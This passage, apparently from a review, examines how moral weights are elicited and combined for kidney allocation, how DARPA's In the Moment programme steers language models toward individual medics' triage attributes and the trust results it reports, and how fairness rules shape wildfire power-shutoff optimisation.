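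The participants' views on AI are more relevant to how the formula should be used than to what it should contain. Thirteen saw AI as potentially useful in kidney allocation, but 17 urged caution and substantial human oversight. One liked the idea of following a computer's answer without guilt, while another worried that AI doesn't think like a human. Researchers who treat survey answers as permission to automate decisions would be assuming consent that most of these participants did not give.

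Reasons also matter when circumstances change. Some participants counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. Both groups could have the same weight on drinking, but they should disagree about a patient who has stopped. Twenty interviews can't establish how common any of this is, and people's explanations may not match how they really decided, but the interviews show that the linear model leaves out things people consider important.

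### Asking the same question again

An interviewer's questions may change people's minds. Boerstler and colleagues studied judgements made without such questions. They invited people to ten sessions over two weeks and hid the same six pairs of patients in each, varying the order in which the patients and their features appeared. After excluding people who answered fewer than half the questions, they had 19 participants in the first study and 52 in the second.

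People almost always repeated their answer when nearly everyone favoured the same patient. On the three hard pairs in the second study, they gave their own more frequent answer only 86 to 88% of the time, on a measure that can't fall below 50%. Only five of the 52 participants answered every repeated pair the same way each time. Haste doesn't seem to be the reason, since people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for one pair). They were least consistent when the weights fitted to their own answers gave the two patients similar scores.

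The Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will waver on close calls, so this wavering is compatible with fixed weights. It is still a problem, because close calls reveal the most about where someone's preference switches from one option to the other.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 74% or so for models of two different people. Estimation error explains some of the disagreement between models of the same person, because even a simulated participant who followed one rule perfectly reached only 88 or 89% agreement. The researchers take the remaining gap as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. This may go too far, since a real person with constant weights would hesitate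 over close calls and might answer them inconsistently, which the simulated participant never did.

The participants were Americans recruited online who had nothing at stake, and doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently. It is also unclear how a designer should treat a changed answer. It could be a change in the person's moral views or just noise, the two possibilities in the title of *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a later kidney study that again repeats six pairs within and across sessions. The designer should average the answers if the change is noise, but use the second if the person has reconsidered.

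Better formulas can at least handle thresholds. The two-stage model in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) first "edits" each feature, for example by ignoring it or by treating any number of children as one. It then adds up the edited values and applies a rule such as Bradley-Terry. How it edits one feature can depend on another. The ordinary linear model is the special case in which editing a feature means multiplying it by a weight.

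On the choices from Boerstler's two studies, the version of the new model with the Bradley-Terry rule predicted 90% of held-out answers in each, while ordinary logistic regression predicted 90% and 89%. The gain in accuracy is negligible, and the better argument for the new model is that it revealed two patterns in one participant's choices that logistic regression missed. Having any dependents mattered much more than how many, and extra years of life counted only for patients without dependents. It is harder to establish whether people really decide this way, because the researchers knew the true rules only for simulated decision-makers. For those, the new model scored 89% and logistic regression 85%.

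### Combining many people's weights

A hospital can't run a different allocation system for each member of the public, so someone has to combine their judgements. Noothigattu and colleagues did this with data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should sacrifice. They fitted a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model to each of 1.3 million visitors, then averaged the weights. In a new dilemma, the system would choose the option with the highest total under the average weights.

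They also proved that, given this averaged model, most common voting rules would accept that option as a winner. The choice of voting rule seems unimportant only because the models are averaged first. As a check, they simulated votes among the individual models, and the averaged model picked the same winner 98% of the time with two options and 95% with ten. This shows that the average summarises the individual models well, but it doesn't test whether those models represented the voters accurately. The average visitor had judged about 14 pairs, fewer than the 23 features in the model.

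Averaging can shortchange minorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, consider two groups, each unanimous within itself, and treat each group's weights as an arrow. If the arrows have equal length and cases vary evenly in every direction, then:

minority's share of disputed cases = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between minority and majority)

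The minority prevails in a smaller share of disputed cases as its disagreement with the majority grows. Suppose the minority makes up 30% of the population and the two groups' arrows are at right angles, which means that the groups disagree about half of all pairs. The average arrow lies 23 degrees from the majority's, so the minority prevails in 23/90, or 26%, of disputed cases. If the groups disagree about five pairs in six, the angle is 150 degrees and the minority prevails in only 13% of disputed cases, because the arrows largely cancel out and what is left points mostly in the majority's direction.

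A majority vote on each case would be worse for the minority than averaging, because the minority would always lose. Taking the median of each weight, which Feffer and colleagues also examine, would be worse for the minority too. But averaging has another weakness, because groups can gain by exaggerating their weights. The majority can always misreport its weights to cancel the minority's influence. In every stable outcome, where neither group could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute.

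Picking one person at random and following their weights would give the minority its full 30% on average, and nobody would gain by lying. Critics think this leaves momentous decisions too much to chance. The objection seems weaker if the system draws a new person for each of thousands of cases, but then two identical patients could get different answers on the same day. Feffer and colleagues recommend discussion alongside voting, and Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group deliberates until it agrees on a policy. The percentages here are only illustrative, because real groups are less uniform than the two in the model.

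*Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that many methods of combining moral evaluations break the weak Pareto principle when they ignore the context of each judgement. Under this principle, if everyone ranks one option above another, the combined ranking must do the same.

Pooling everyone's answers and fitting a single model doesn't avoid the problem of how to combine conflicting judgements. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, 2026) points out that a model that learns from such judgements is already combining them. According to *Justice After Identity* (2026), a single moderate answer can also conceal several clusters of people with incompatible values. If half the public would give parents priority and the other half would ignore whether someone has children, a moderate weight on having children matches neither group's view.

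### Whose judgements should count

The choice of participants can matter as much as the choice of formula. Keswani and colleagues summarise earlier research on kidneys, which found that specialists tend to put health factors first and would rather leave social considerations to policymakers. Patients and transplant recipients in the UK and Australia consider both medical and personal facts, such as age, and disagree about how to balance total benefit against fair distribution. Another study found significant differences between the policies that ethicists, health professionals and the public prefer.

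Patients know what years on dialysis are like, and their lives can depend on the allocation rules. But those already on the waiting list have an interest in rules that favour people like themselves, and a survey of the list misses anyone who never got onto it. Clinicians know best which facts predict a good outcome. This is a reason to trust their forecasts, but it doesn't make them experts on whether a parent should come before a childless patient.

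There is a case for asking the public, whose members donate the organs, help pay for the system and may one day need a kidney themselves, but most of them have never had to think about who should get one. Policymakers answer to voters and courts and can consider the system as a whole, but they are exposed to lobbying and may never meet a patient. It seems sensible to leave the forecasts to clinicians and bring in the other groups for the weights, although this doesn't settle how much each group's views should count.

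People with a direct interest in the outcome may also answer more carefully. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that Moral Machine visitors may have been poorly informed or hasty. They contrast them with participants in a project at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food, where a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees judged which organisations should receive deliveries. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. A group this small is easier to inform than a million people, but someone has to choose its members.

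### From "people weigh it so" to "the system should weigh it so"

Weights from even a large, careful and representative survey describe how people choose, but a designer who builds them into a system treats them as a measure of what matters. Noothigattu and colleagues criticise a parallel project on kidney exchange for this. The project estimated weights for eight types of patient from the answers of 289 online workers, then used them to break ties between possible sets of transplants, as if the weights measured the benefit to society. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that the young patient's transplant is worth nine times as much. Nearly everyone would give a kidney to the patient who gains an extra month if all else were equal, but such wide agreement doesn't show that a month is worth a lot.

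Choosing between two patients also differs from choosing a policy. Someone might favour a parent over a childless patient every time and still object to a system in which childless people rarely get a kidney. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proposes instead asking people what results they want from the whole system, then using software to find the policy that best achieves them. These questions are closer to the decision designers face, but they are probably harder to answer, since few people have intuitions about waiting-list statistics.

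The strongest reason to use public judgements is democratic. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that the public and those affected have a legitimate interest in influencing the decisions that go into an AI system, especially when the stakes are high. On this view, people's moral weights have some authority because the system will govern them, even if they are not experts. The paper accepts that participation does not guarantee good outcomes, and it leaves open who the stakeholders are. Another reason is that individuals' odd mistakes tend to cancel out in a large group.

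Averaging people's judgements doesn't cancel out the mistakes they share. The Moral Machine described its characters by sex, age, fitness and occupation, among other things, so any common prejudice about them would become a weight. In the kidney interviews, almost everyone volunteered that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count. But several wanted to count criminal records, which others thought unfair because of existing bias in society. A system that counted criminal records could therefore disadvantage a group without using any of the features that almost everyone ruled out.

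One remedy is to limit what preferences can decide. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, would set an objective floor and allow for different values only above it. This would stop a majority from voting to deny a minority treatment, but people disagree about what belongs in the floor as well as about the weights. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks developers to report what they have ruled out, who decided it and whether the limit silences some groups more than others. The survey's designers would have the same duty. If they leave race off the patient descriptions, they have already set a limit, and they can defend it without claiming that the participants chose it.

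## Steering a language model to a decision-maker's values

Moral weights averaged over a population may not match those of anyone in it. DARPA's battlefield triage programme, In the Moment, instead fits the software to a particular person. Its researchers measure how that person makes hard decisions, then steer a language model to choose as that person would.

### A programme for cases in which experts disagree

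DARPA launched the programme in March 2022. Its announcement noted that two experienced military leaders in the same battlefield situation may decide differently (DARPA, 2022). The call for proposals, DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), explains that developers normally test software against answers people agree on, such as what a photograph shows. When trusted experts disagree and there is no right answer, developers have no error rate to show a doubtful user. DARPA proposed that people might instead trust software that decides as someone they already trust would, where trust means being willing to delegate the decision.

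The call also argues against one fixed rule for everyone. Developers of self-driving cars can decide in advance how much weight to give each risk, because the rules of the road hardly change from day to day. But military rules of engagement and commanders' intentions differ between situations and can change in the middle of one.

DARPA gave two examples of how forces might eventually use the technology. In the first, soldiers with little medical training rely on software that imitates a group of experienced triage experts. In the second, software in a combat hospital imitates the senior surgeon in command, who would probably have to answer for its decisions. In both, the software decides without human supervision, which the military calls "human off the loop".

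DARPA planned a 24-month first phase on triage in small units, in which the software had to match a group of experts, and an 18-month second phase on mass-casualty triage, in which it had to match one individual. When the second phase began in April 2025, it added cyber defence, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of two organisations that DARPA (2023) chose to build the algorithms. In cyber defence, the competing values are the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. For example, disconnecting a server during an attack keeps its data secret but cuts off everyone who needs them. Kitware also presents delegation without a human in the loop as a feature of the second phase, but DARPA had stated that aim in 2022. The programme has also paid for civilian research, including *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*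 (2025).

### The attributes

A decision-maker attribute is a measurable tendency in how someone decides hard cases. The programme's recent triage experiments use four attributes, defined in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues, undated slides). An earlier dataset built for the same purpose, from *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), has six. The two lists only partly overlap.

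| Current attribute | What it measures | Nearest attribute in the 2024 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation | Moral desert |
| Affiliation focus | How far someone favours patients with closer ties to their own military unit | Fairness, at its low end |
| Personal safety | How far someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous | None |
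| Search or stay | How far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the current ones | Continuing care, reversed |

Fairness in the 2024 dataset meant ignoring group membership, identity and past actions, so it partly overlapped with moral desert. The two newer attributes can describe a medic who favours their own unit but doesn't care who was to blame. Three older attributes have no close equivalent among the current four: protocol focus (following the rules even when an exception seems sensible), risk aversion (preferring predictable outcomes) and utilitarianism (trying to save the most people). None of the current attributes directly measures how much a medic cares about saving the most lives.

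Another team in the programme does measure this attribute. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) calls it "volume of life" and pairs it with "quality of life", a preference for patients who are expected to function well after treatment. There is no standard list of attributes, and DARPA told small companies in its *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* that it still wanted research on which ones predict trust.

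### Measuring a tendency without a right answer

If no answer is right, researchers need another way to determine what a decision reveals about the person who made it. For the study by Hu and colleagues, cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios in which one option plainly reflects a high level of an attribute and another a low level. Whoever wrote a scenario labelled its options, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. A scenario can therefore have a right answer about which option shows favouritism, for example, while leaving open whether favouritism is wrong.

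The weakness of this approach is that people can choose the same option for different reasons, as in the kidney interviews. One medic might treat a soldier from their own unit first out of loyalty, and another because that soldier can help with the other casualties. The label "high affiliation focus" fits only the medic who acts out of loyalty.

Cohn and colleagues looked for outside evidence by comparing people's triage decisions with their answers to established psychological questionnaires, which covered risk aversion and deference to rules, among other things. In their first study, ten people worked through three scenarios and made 28 decisions in total. Experts scored each decision on three attributes: willingness to deny care, concern for quality of life, and concern for the mission. The participants fell into distinct clusters. Ten people are too few to establish what the clusters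 are, but the study gave the researchers some reason to think that decision styles differ in measurable ways.

Cohn and colleagues also stopped describing a person by a single number, because a medic who always picks moderate options and one who switches between extremes can both average 0.5. They smooth each person's answers into a curve that shows how often the person makes each kind of choice. They estimate that an accurate curve takes 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario, more than they could ask, so they rely on the smoothing to make up for missing data.

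To compare a medic's curve with a system's, they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each curve lies from the average of the two:

divergence = ½ D(medic, average) + ½ D(system, average)

D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap. As an invented example with only two kinds of decision, suppose a medic chooses to save the most lives in 80% of cases. A system that does so in 70% of cases has a divergence of about 0.01 from the medic, and one that does so in 20% has a divergence of 0.28. In an internal test, single-number targets had produced alignment scores between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for decisions that the researchers had designed to match perfectly. Targets expressed as curves spread the scores out more.

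### From a target to a decision

An alignment target is the set of attribute values that a system should match when it chooses. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe a method for matching one, which Kitware uses in its triage software. The whole process has four steps:

1. A person answers a series of scenarios, and researchers work out a value from 0 to 1 for each attribute.
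2. Those values become the alignment target.
3. For each new case, a language model scores every option on every attribute.
4. A short calculation finds the option whose scores are closest to the target.

The language model therefore never chooses an option itself. Closeness is ordinary straight-line distance, which for two attributes is:

distance = √((target₁ − option₁)² + (target₂ − option₂)²)

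Suppose a medic's target is 0.8 for merit focus and 0.2 for affiliation focus. Option A is to treat a soldier from a neighbouring platoon who was hurt while rescuing others, and the model scores it 0.9 and 0.6. Option B is to treat an allied soldier who may have been a little careless, and the model scores it 0.5 and 0.3. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

distance to A = √(0.1² + 0.4²) = 0.41

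distance to B = √(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.32

The system picks B. A is the better match on merit, but it reflects far more loyalty to nearby units than this medic shows.

The 0.8 is a target rather than a weight, so an option can show too much merit focus as well as too little. In a weighted sum, a higher score always helps an option, or always hurts it if the weight is negative. The formula does weight the two attributes equally, since it counts a gap on one as much as a gap on the other. If the gap on merit counted twice, the squared distances would be 0.18 for A and 0.19 for B, and the system would pick A. Adams and colleagues leave uneven weights to future work. Kitware has since added a step that predicts how relevant each attribute is to the case, so the software's choice now depends on that prediction as well as on how closely each option matches the medic's values.

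Medical need affects the result only if one of the attributes covers it or the model factors it into the options' scores, because the formula has no separate term for it.

### How accurately models follow a target

The programme's earliest method, from 2024, relied mainly on instructions. Hu and colleagues described to the model what a high or low level of an attribute looks like, then asked it to choose. This is called zero-shot prompting because the model sees no worked examples. To make the results more stable, they sampled ten answers to each question, five under the "high" description and five under the "low" one. An answer gained support if it appeared under the intended description and lost support if it appeared under the opposite one.

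With steering, the best model tested, a version of Llama 2, chose the option matching the target 83.0% of the time for high targets and 86.4% for low ones. Without steering, it scored about 50% on each. A model that gives the same answer for both targets matches exactly one of them, so it averages 50%. Steering failed with another model, Falcon, which stayed below 50%. The dataset is very small for some attributes. Only three scenarios test protocol focus, which gives six answers across both targets, so one different answer changes accuracy on that attribute by 17 percentage points.

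*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) introduces software for comparing steering methods side by side. Four newer models with zero-shot prompts averaged between 65.7% and 75.3% on the same scenarios. Kaleido, a model trained on a dataset of human values, did better, and its largest version scored 82.6%.

Adams and colleagues developed a scoring method called few-shot comparative regression. For each attribute, the model is given five worked examples, compares all the options together, and writes a reason before scoring each one. They tested the method on two sets of ordinary questions and chatbot replies, not on triage. The first set used moral questions from Reddit, with targets combining up to six values, such as care, loyalty and authority. The method found the best match 58 to 59% of the time, compared with about 55% for prompting. The second set rated replies for qualities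 such as correctness and length, and offered only two replies per question, so guessing would be right half the time. There, the method reached 59% with a small model and 68% with a large one, compared with 52% and 57% for prompting.

These modest gains show how hard it is to match several attributes at once. When a target included all five qualities in the second set, prompting the smaller models did no better than guessing. With the scoring method, however, the model only has to score the options once. The calculation can then match the options to any target, and a user can inspect the scores to see why one ranked highest.

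In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) return to something like a weighted sum. The model first lists the relevant facts about each option in a table. It then gives each fact a weight, drops those with little weight, and writes a formula for the total. The system chooses the option with the highest total. On a corrected version of the triage dataset with 200 cases, GPT-4o matched high targets 90.5% of the time and low targets 68.0% of the time using this method, compared with 88.0% and 22.0% using plain prompting.

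The gap between high and low targets comes from the model's own bias. With no target, GPT-4o chose the "high" option in 85.5% of cases, so it is much easier to steer towards the choices of a medic who is fair and follows the rules than towards those of one who bends rules or plays favourites. Chen and colleagues reduced this bias but did not remove it. Three people checked the system's work and found most errors in the step where the model assigns weights and discards facts.

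The models in these four studies date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the studies are more useful for comparing methods than for judging what current systems can do.

### Whether people trust a system that decides as they do

DARPA mainly measures success by how often triage professionals would rather delegate to the aligned system than to a baseline, which can be the same system with the attributes switched off. The target was 60% in the first phase and 85% in the second. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes these figures as the share of human decisions delegated to AI, which would be a far more ambitious goal.

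In the first attempts to link alignment with trust, Cohn and colleagues asked 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics to rate anonymous decision-makers, without telling them which were software. Alignment did not predict trust for either volume of life or quality of life. The researchers thought they had asked too few questions, and that participants had often lacked the information to apply their usual strategy. In the next trial they added an injury severity score for each patient and showed participants the options the decision-maker had rejected. Alignment then predicted trust for volume of life, but results for quality of life remained weak.

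The researchers then replaced the fixed scores that experts had assigned to each answer. The new method estimated what an answer reveals about an attribute from how a larger group of people had answered both that question and some simpler trade-offs. When the researchers rescored the same trial, alignment predicted trust for both attributes. This is weaker evidence than a new trial would have been, because they developed the new scoring after seeing the old scoring fail.

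McVay and colleagues report a larger study with 64 military medical staff, most of them probably combat medics. The researchers measured each participant's attributes and picked the targets that matched that person most and least closely. Participants then saw decisions from an aligned system, a misaligned one and a baseline, and rated how much they trusted each. Trust rose with alignment, both for single attributes (a correlation of 0.22) and for several at once (0.23).

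Correlations of this size mean that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. In the forced choices, however, participants preferred the aligned system to the baseline 85% of the time. These results are compatible because trust ratings vary for many reasons, including how trusting a person is in general, whereas someone choosing between two systems needs only a slight preference for one. The 85% equals DARPA's target for the second phase, but it doesn't show that medics would let the system decide unsupervised, since they had to pick one of the two systems and could not keep the decision for themselves.

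Answering questions about triage is also different from doing it, so McVay and colleagues compared people's attribute scores with their behaviour in a virtual-reality simulation that let them move around freely. They report that the scores predicted, among other things, the order in which people treated patients, whom they evacuated and how they reacted to a threat, but the slides don't include effect sizes. The title of an October 2025 journal article gives its main finding: *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*.

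Civilians seem to react similarly. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of 263 people recruited online who had no triage training. Each made a series of triage choices, then rated their trust in a fictional decision-maker that made the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. Making the same choice as the participant raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 87%.

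The study also compared explanations that were always visible, hidden behind a button, or absent. Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when people already agree with the decision, but their figures don't support this. They found no significant interaction between agreement and explanation, and leaving out explanations seemed, if anything, to matter less to people who agreed.

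### Agreement and good judgement

Even if all these findings hold, one could object that trusting a system that agrees with you is no evidence that the system is right. The civilians in the pilot had no training, and they trusted decision-makers who chose as they had. A medic with poor judgement would presumably trust a faithful copy of that judgement. The copy might also remove a useful check, because a colleague who disagrees can make the medic think again, and people already tend to accept a machine's advice too readily.

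DARPA proposes that the system copy only people whom others already trust with these decisions, and only in cases that have no right answer. This works for some choices, but experts who disagree about which of two badly injured patients to treat first can still agree that both come before a patient with a sprained ankle. A high alignment score doesn't show that a decision is within the range these experts would accept. DARPA wants people to have good reason to trust the system, not just be willing to. *When should machines decide*, its page for a podcast on the programme, describes AI that people would trust "and not be foolish to do so".

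*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that, before delegating to a system, a rational person would consider not only whether it shares their values but also how accurate its beliefs are and what actions it can take. Trusting a system whatever the problem would require almost perfect alignment and complete confidence in its beliefs, which is rarely realistic. DARPA deliberately left part of this out of In the Moment by excluding research on sensors and perception, and in the main tests the algorithms receive the facts of each scenario in a form they can process. A system that shares a surgeon's values exactly could still choose the wrong patient for surgery if it misread a pulse.

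### Copying a medic's partiality

Two of the four current attributes, affiliation focus and merit focus, are hard to reconcile with medical ethics. A medic with a high affiliation focus treats members of their own unit sooner, and one with a high merit focus treats blameless patients first. Neither unit membership nor blamelessness is a medical reason, and Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which medics treat wounded soldiers.

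Medics could perhaps defend such preferences as tie-breakers between patients with equally urgent needs, but the software can apply them more widely. In one example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a car has hit a thief and a person trying to stop the thief. The thief's injuries are more serious, and the unsteered model treats the thief first. When steered toward high moral desert, the model treats the other person first because of their greater "moral merit", which is the correct answer in the dataset.

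A model also loses marks if it insists on impartiality when the target is low fairness. Chen and colleagues define low fairness as a willingness to favour people from one's own unit, people with high social status or people one gets on with, and they describe this as serving the military's "strategic and moral objectives". Some of the progress on low targets therefore comes from getting models to drop scruples that a medic ought to have.

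The programme's researchers can reply that no system is neutral. An unsteered model also has leanings, as GPT-4o's 85.5% shows, and nobody in the field chose them. McVay and colleagues contrast the usual approach, which gives a system one fixed set of values for everyone, with alignment that adapts to the user, the task and the setting. If a commander must answer for what the system does, there is a case for having it follow that commander's judgement instead of a developer's. The position paper *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods that Mirror Human Reasoning* adds that people find a system easier to understand when it reasons as they do. This could help them notice its mistakes.

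This reply is convincing for search or stay. Whether to look for more casualties or keep treating the ones already found depends on the terrain, the mission and the number of medics, and good medics will disagree. Personal safety is similar, although the attribute has to refer to the person who carries out the software's decisions, since software has no safety of its own. The reply is much weaker for affiliation and merit, because the Convention also binds the commander, and a commander who may not rank the wounded by unit may not delegate that ranking to software either.

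The method can avoid this problem because the target doesn't have to match the person exactly. A military medical service could measure all four attributes, set affiliation focus to zero in every target, and match individual medics only on the attributes where the law allows them discretion. Such limits could be part of the certification model for triage algorithms that DARPA asked its policy team to draft. But a target of zero only makes impartial options score better, and the system might still choose a partial one if it matched the other attributes closely. Prohibiting such options outright would be safer, though the trust results suggest that medics who favour their own unit would probably trust an impartial system a little less.

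## Choosing who loses power, and other infrastructure decisions

A power company that switches off lines to prevent wildfires has to choose whether whole towns lose electricity. *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty* (Greenough, Murakami and colleagues, 2025) reports that power equipment causes less than 10% of reported wildfire ignitions in California, but was responsible for nine of the state's twenty most destructive wildfires. Fires started by power equipment often begin in extreme weather, when they also spread fastest. On 12 January 2025, with gusts reaching 58 miles per hour, the utility PG&E began switching off lines in the mountains north of Los Angeles. It declared the last area safe almost 65 hours later, according to its report to the state regulator (PG&E, 2025).

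### The shutoff problem as a formula

The software decides for each line whether it stays on. Let z be 1 for a line that stays on and 0 for a line that is off, let r be the fire risk of running that line, and let s be the demand that goes unserved in each place. One version of the problem is a weighted sum:

minimise λ × (sum of z × r over all lines) + (1 − λ) × (sum of s over all places)

Setting λ to 1 counts only fire risk and shuts off every risky line, while setting it to 0 counts only outages and keeps the lines on. Choosing a value in between means deciding how many megawatt-hours of lost power are worth one unit of fire risk. This is hard to judge because many models measure fire risk with a unitless index of how easily vegetation burns.

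Pollack, Piansky and colleagues (2024), in *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids*, avoid this exchange rate by minimising unserved demand under a daily limit on fire risk:

sum of z × r ≤ allowed risk

Someone still has to choose the allowed risk, so the moral choice moves from λ to the limit.

The physics of the grid restricts the options. In each place, the power that arrives or is generated there must equal the power that people use or that flows onwards. A line that is off carries nothing, and a line that is on has a maximum flow. Operators also can't send power down a route of their choice. In the usual approximation, the flow on a line depends on a quantity called the voltage angle, θ, at each end:

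flow = b × (θ₁ − θ₂), where b is a constant for that line

Suppose two lines each carry 50 megawatts to a city, and neither can carry more than 80. If the company switches one off, the other would have to carry 100, so the city loses 20 megawatts even though it is still connected. A rule that assesses each line separately doesn't account for this loss.

Assumptions about fire risk also affect who loses power. Greenough and colleagues criticise models built on the assumption that every risky line will start a fire, because several lines in one region have started fires at the same time only five times in 30 years. That assumption makes utilities switch off more than they need to. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) cites research finding that ignition risk can jump once a line carries more than a certain amount of power. Keeping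 the flow below that level could prevent much of the risk with the line still on, but a model that treats each line as either on or off doesn't include this option.

The full calculation is slow for a large grid, so *Machine Learning Guided Optimal Transmission Switching to Mitigate Wildfire Ignition Risk* (2025) uses machine learning to reach decisions faster. It aims to minimise total unserved demand, with a small penalty for each line switched off. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Enhancing Power System Resilience during Wildfires* (2026) similarly reports its success as a reduction in total wildfire-related costs. Neither measure accounts for how losses are divided between towns.

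### Two plans with equal fire risk

Suppose plan A cuts 60 megawatt-hours from one town, and plan B cuts 20 from each of four other towns. Both plans are physically possible and carry the same fire risk, so the choice depends on how the designer counts outages.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total loss | 60 | 80 | A |
| Smallest loss for the worst-hit town | 60 | 20 | B |
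| Smallest total, with the first town's loss multiplied by 1.5 | 90 | 80 | B |

The 1.5 is a vulnerability weight. It represents the assumption that a lost megawatt-hour does more harm in the first town than elsewhere, perhaps because more people there rely on medical equipment at home. Any weight above about 1.33 makes B the better plan.

The unit used to measure losses also matters. Suppose the first town is a city that uses 1,200 megawatt-hours a day, and plan A cuts 5% of its supply. The other four are villages that use 40 each, and plan B cuts half of theirs. Protecting the worst-hit town then means choosing A if the designer measures losses as shares of demand, and B if the designer uses megawatt-hours. Cuts divided equally between towns can also fall unequally on the households within them. *Fairly Wired* (2025) points out that methods which share out power cuts between points on the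 grid are often unfair to individual households.

Designers can also attach the vulnerability weight to the fire instead of the outage. Greenough and colleagues calculate the risk of running a line as:

risk = chance of starting a fire × expected damage × social vulnerability nearby

Giving extra weight to fire risk near a vulnerable community means that a line there uses up more of the allowed risk, so the software is more likely to switch it off. The community is safer from fire but may lose power more often. Giving extra weight to outages has the opposite effect. A utility that promises to "prioritise vulnerable communities" could therefore mean either more power cuts for them or fewer, and should say which.

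### Four stages of one decision

Santa González, Piansky and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that adding a fairness formula is not enough, because designers make ethical choices when they gather data, build the model, present results and act on them. One of their two case studies is the model by Pollack and colleagues, which covers five days in June 2021 on an artificial grid resembling the one in Texas. The model can switch lines off or, for $7 million a mile, bury them so they can stay on without starting a fire.

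The researchers took fire risk from a map of one-kilometre squares, added up the high values along each power line, and matched each census area to a nearby point on the grid. They acknowledge that other methods could give different results. They measured vulnerability with two official indices, which combine facts such as income, housing and ethnicity into one rating per area.

Pollack and colleagues found that these ratings missed the group that lost most. With no lines buried, Indigenous Texans would lose 2.52% of the power they need over the five days, against 1.22% for the whole population. But they make up less than 5% of the population in every area, so an area's rating mostly describes their neighbours. Pollack and colleagues call this "the curse of aggregation". They rebuilt one index around wildfire risk within Texas, and it still missed the areas that lost power.

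The Biden administration's Justice40 initiative aimed to direct 40% of the benefits of federal climate and energy investments to disadvantaged communities. Pollack and colleagues modelled two interpretations of "benefits", money spent and outages avoided, and tried each with both indices. They also tested a rule that minimises the loss of the worst-hit ethnic group. Each rule was used to allocate a budget of $1 billion for burying power lines.

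| Rule | Power lost, everyone | Power lost, Indigenous Texans |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the total | 0.33% | 0.97% |
| Minimise the total, with 40% of benefits for areas rated vulnerable (four versions) | 0.35–0.45% | 0.88–1.41% |
| Protect the worst-hit group | 0.49% | 0.75% |
| Protect the worst-hit group, with the 40% rule (four versions) | 0.41–0.53% | 0.75–0.79% |

The 40% rule on its own left Indigenous Texans worse off in three of its four versions and raised total losses in all four. The researchers think the rule sent money to thinly populated areas or to places where burying a line costs more.

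Protecting the worst-hit group helped, but some of the added losses that came with it seem avoidable. One of the combined versions also cut the Indigenous loss to 0.75%, with an overall loss of 0.45% instead of 0.49%, and every other group lost less too. A rule based only on the worst-hit group's loss does nothing to prevent needless losses elsewhere. The researchers corrected for this afterwards by recalculating the power flows, but they didn't change the choice of lines.

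The remaining burden also falls partly on people who were already badly off. Under that better version, Hispanic Texans, the second worst-hit group, would lose 0.64% of their power, up from 0.48%. A utility also has to protect places rather than ethnic groups, because it can't choose which households on a street to supply by ethnicity. Most people who benefit from a rule meant for Indigenous Texans would therefore be their non-Indigenous neighbours.

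**Presentation.** Researchers usually report such costs as a "price of fairness", which de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, describe as the efficiency given up to reach a fair outcome. For power supply, it is commonly:

price of fairness = (most power deliverable − power delivered under the fair plan) / most power deliverable

In the Texas example, raising the overall loss from 0.33% to 0.45% gives a price of about 0.12%, but it also means 36% more lost power. Both figures are correct, and a policymaker's decision may well depend on which one they see.

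Santa González and colleagues want researchers to explain such trade-offs to policymakers and show communities how each option would affect them. They also warn that optimisation software typically returns only one plan, even when others score equally well. The other plans may spread the losses differently, so decision-makers should see several.

Burying a power line affects who loses power, and that effect lasts for many years, so Santa González and colleagues recommend continued monitoring and new calculations as data arrive. They also insist that the software should support human decisions, not replace them. Their paper is a guide to reflection, and they did not test whether following it leads to better decisions.

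### The price of fairness in restoring power

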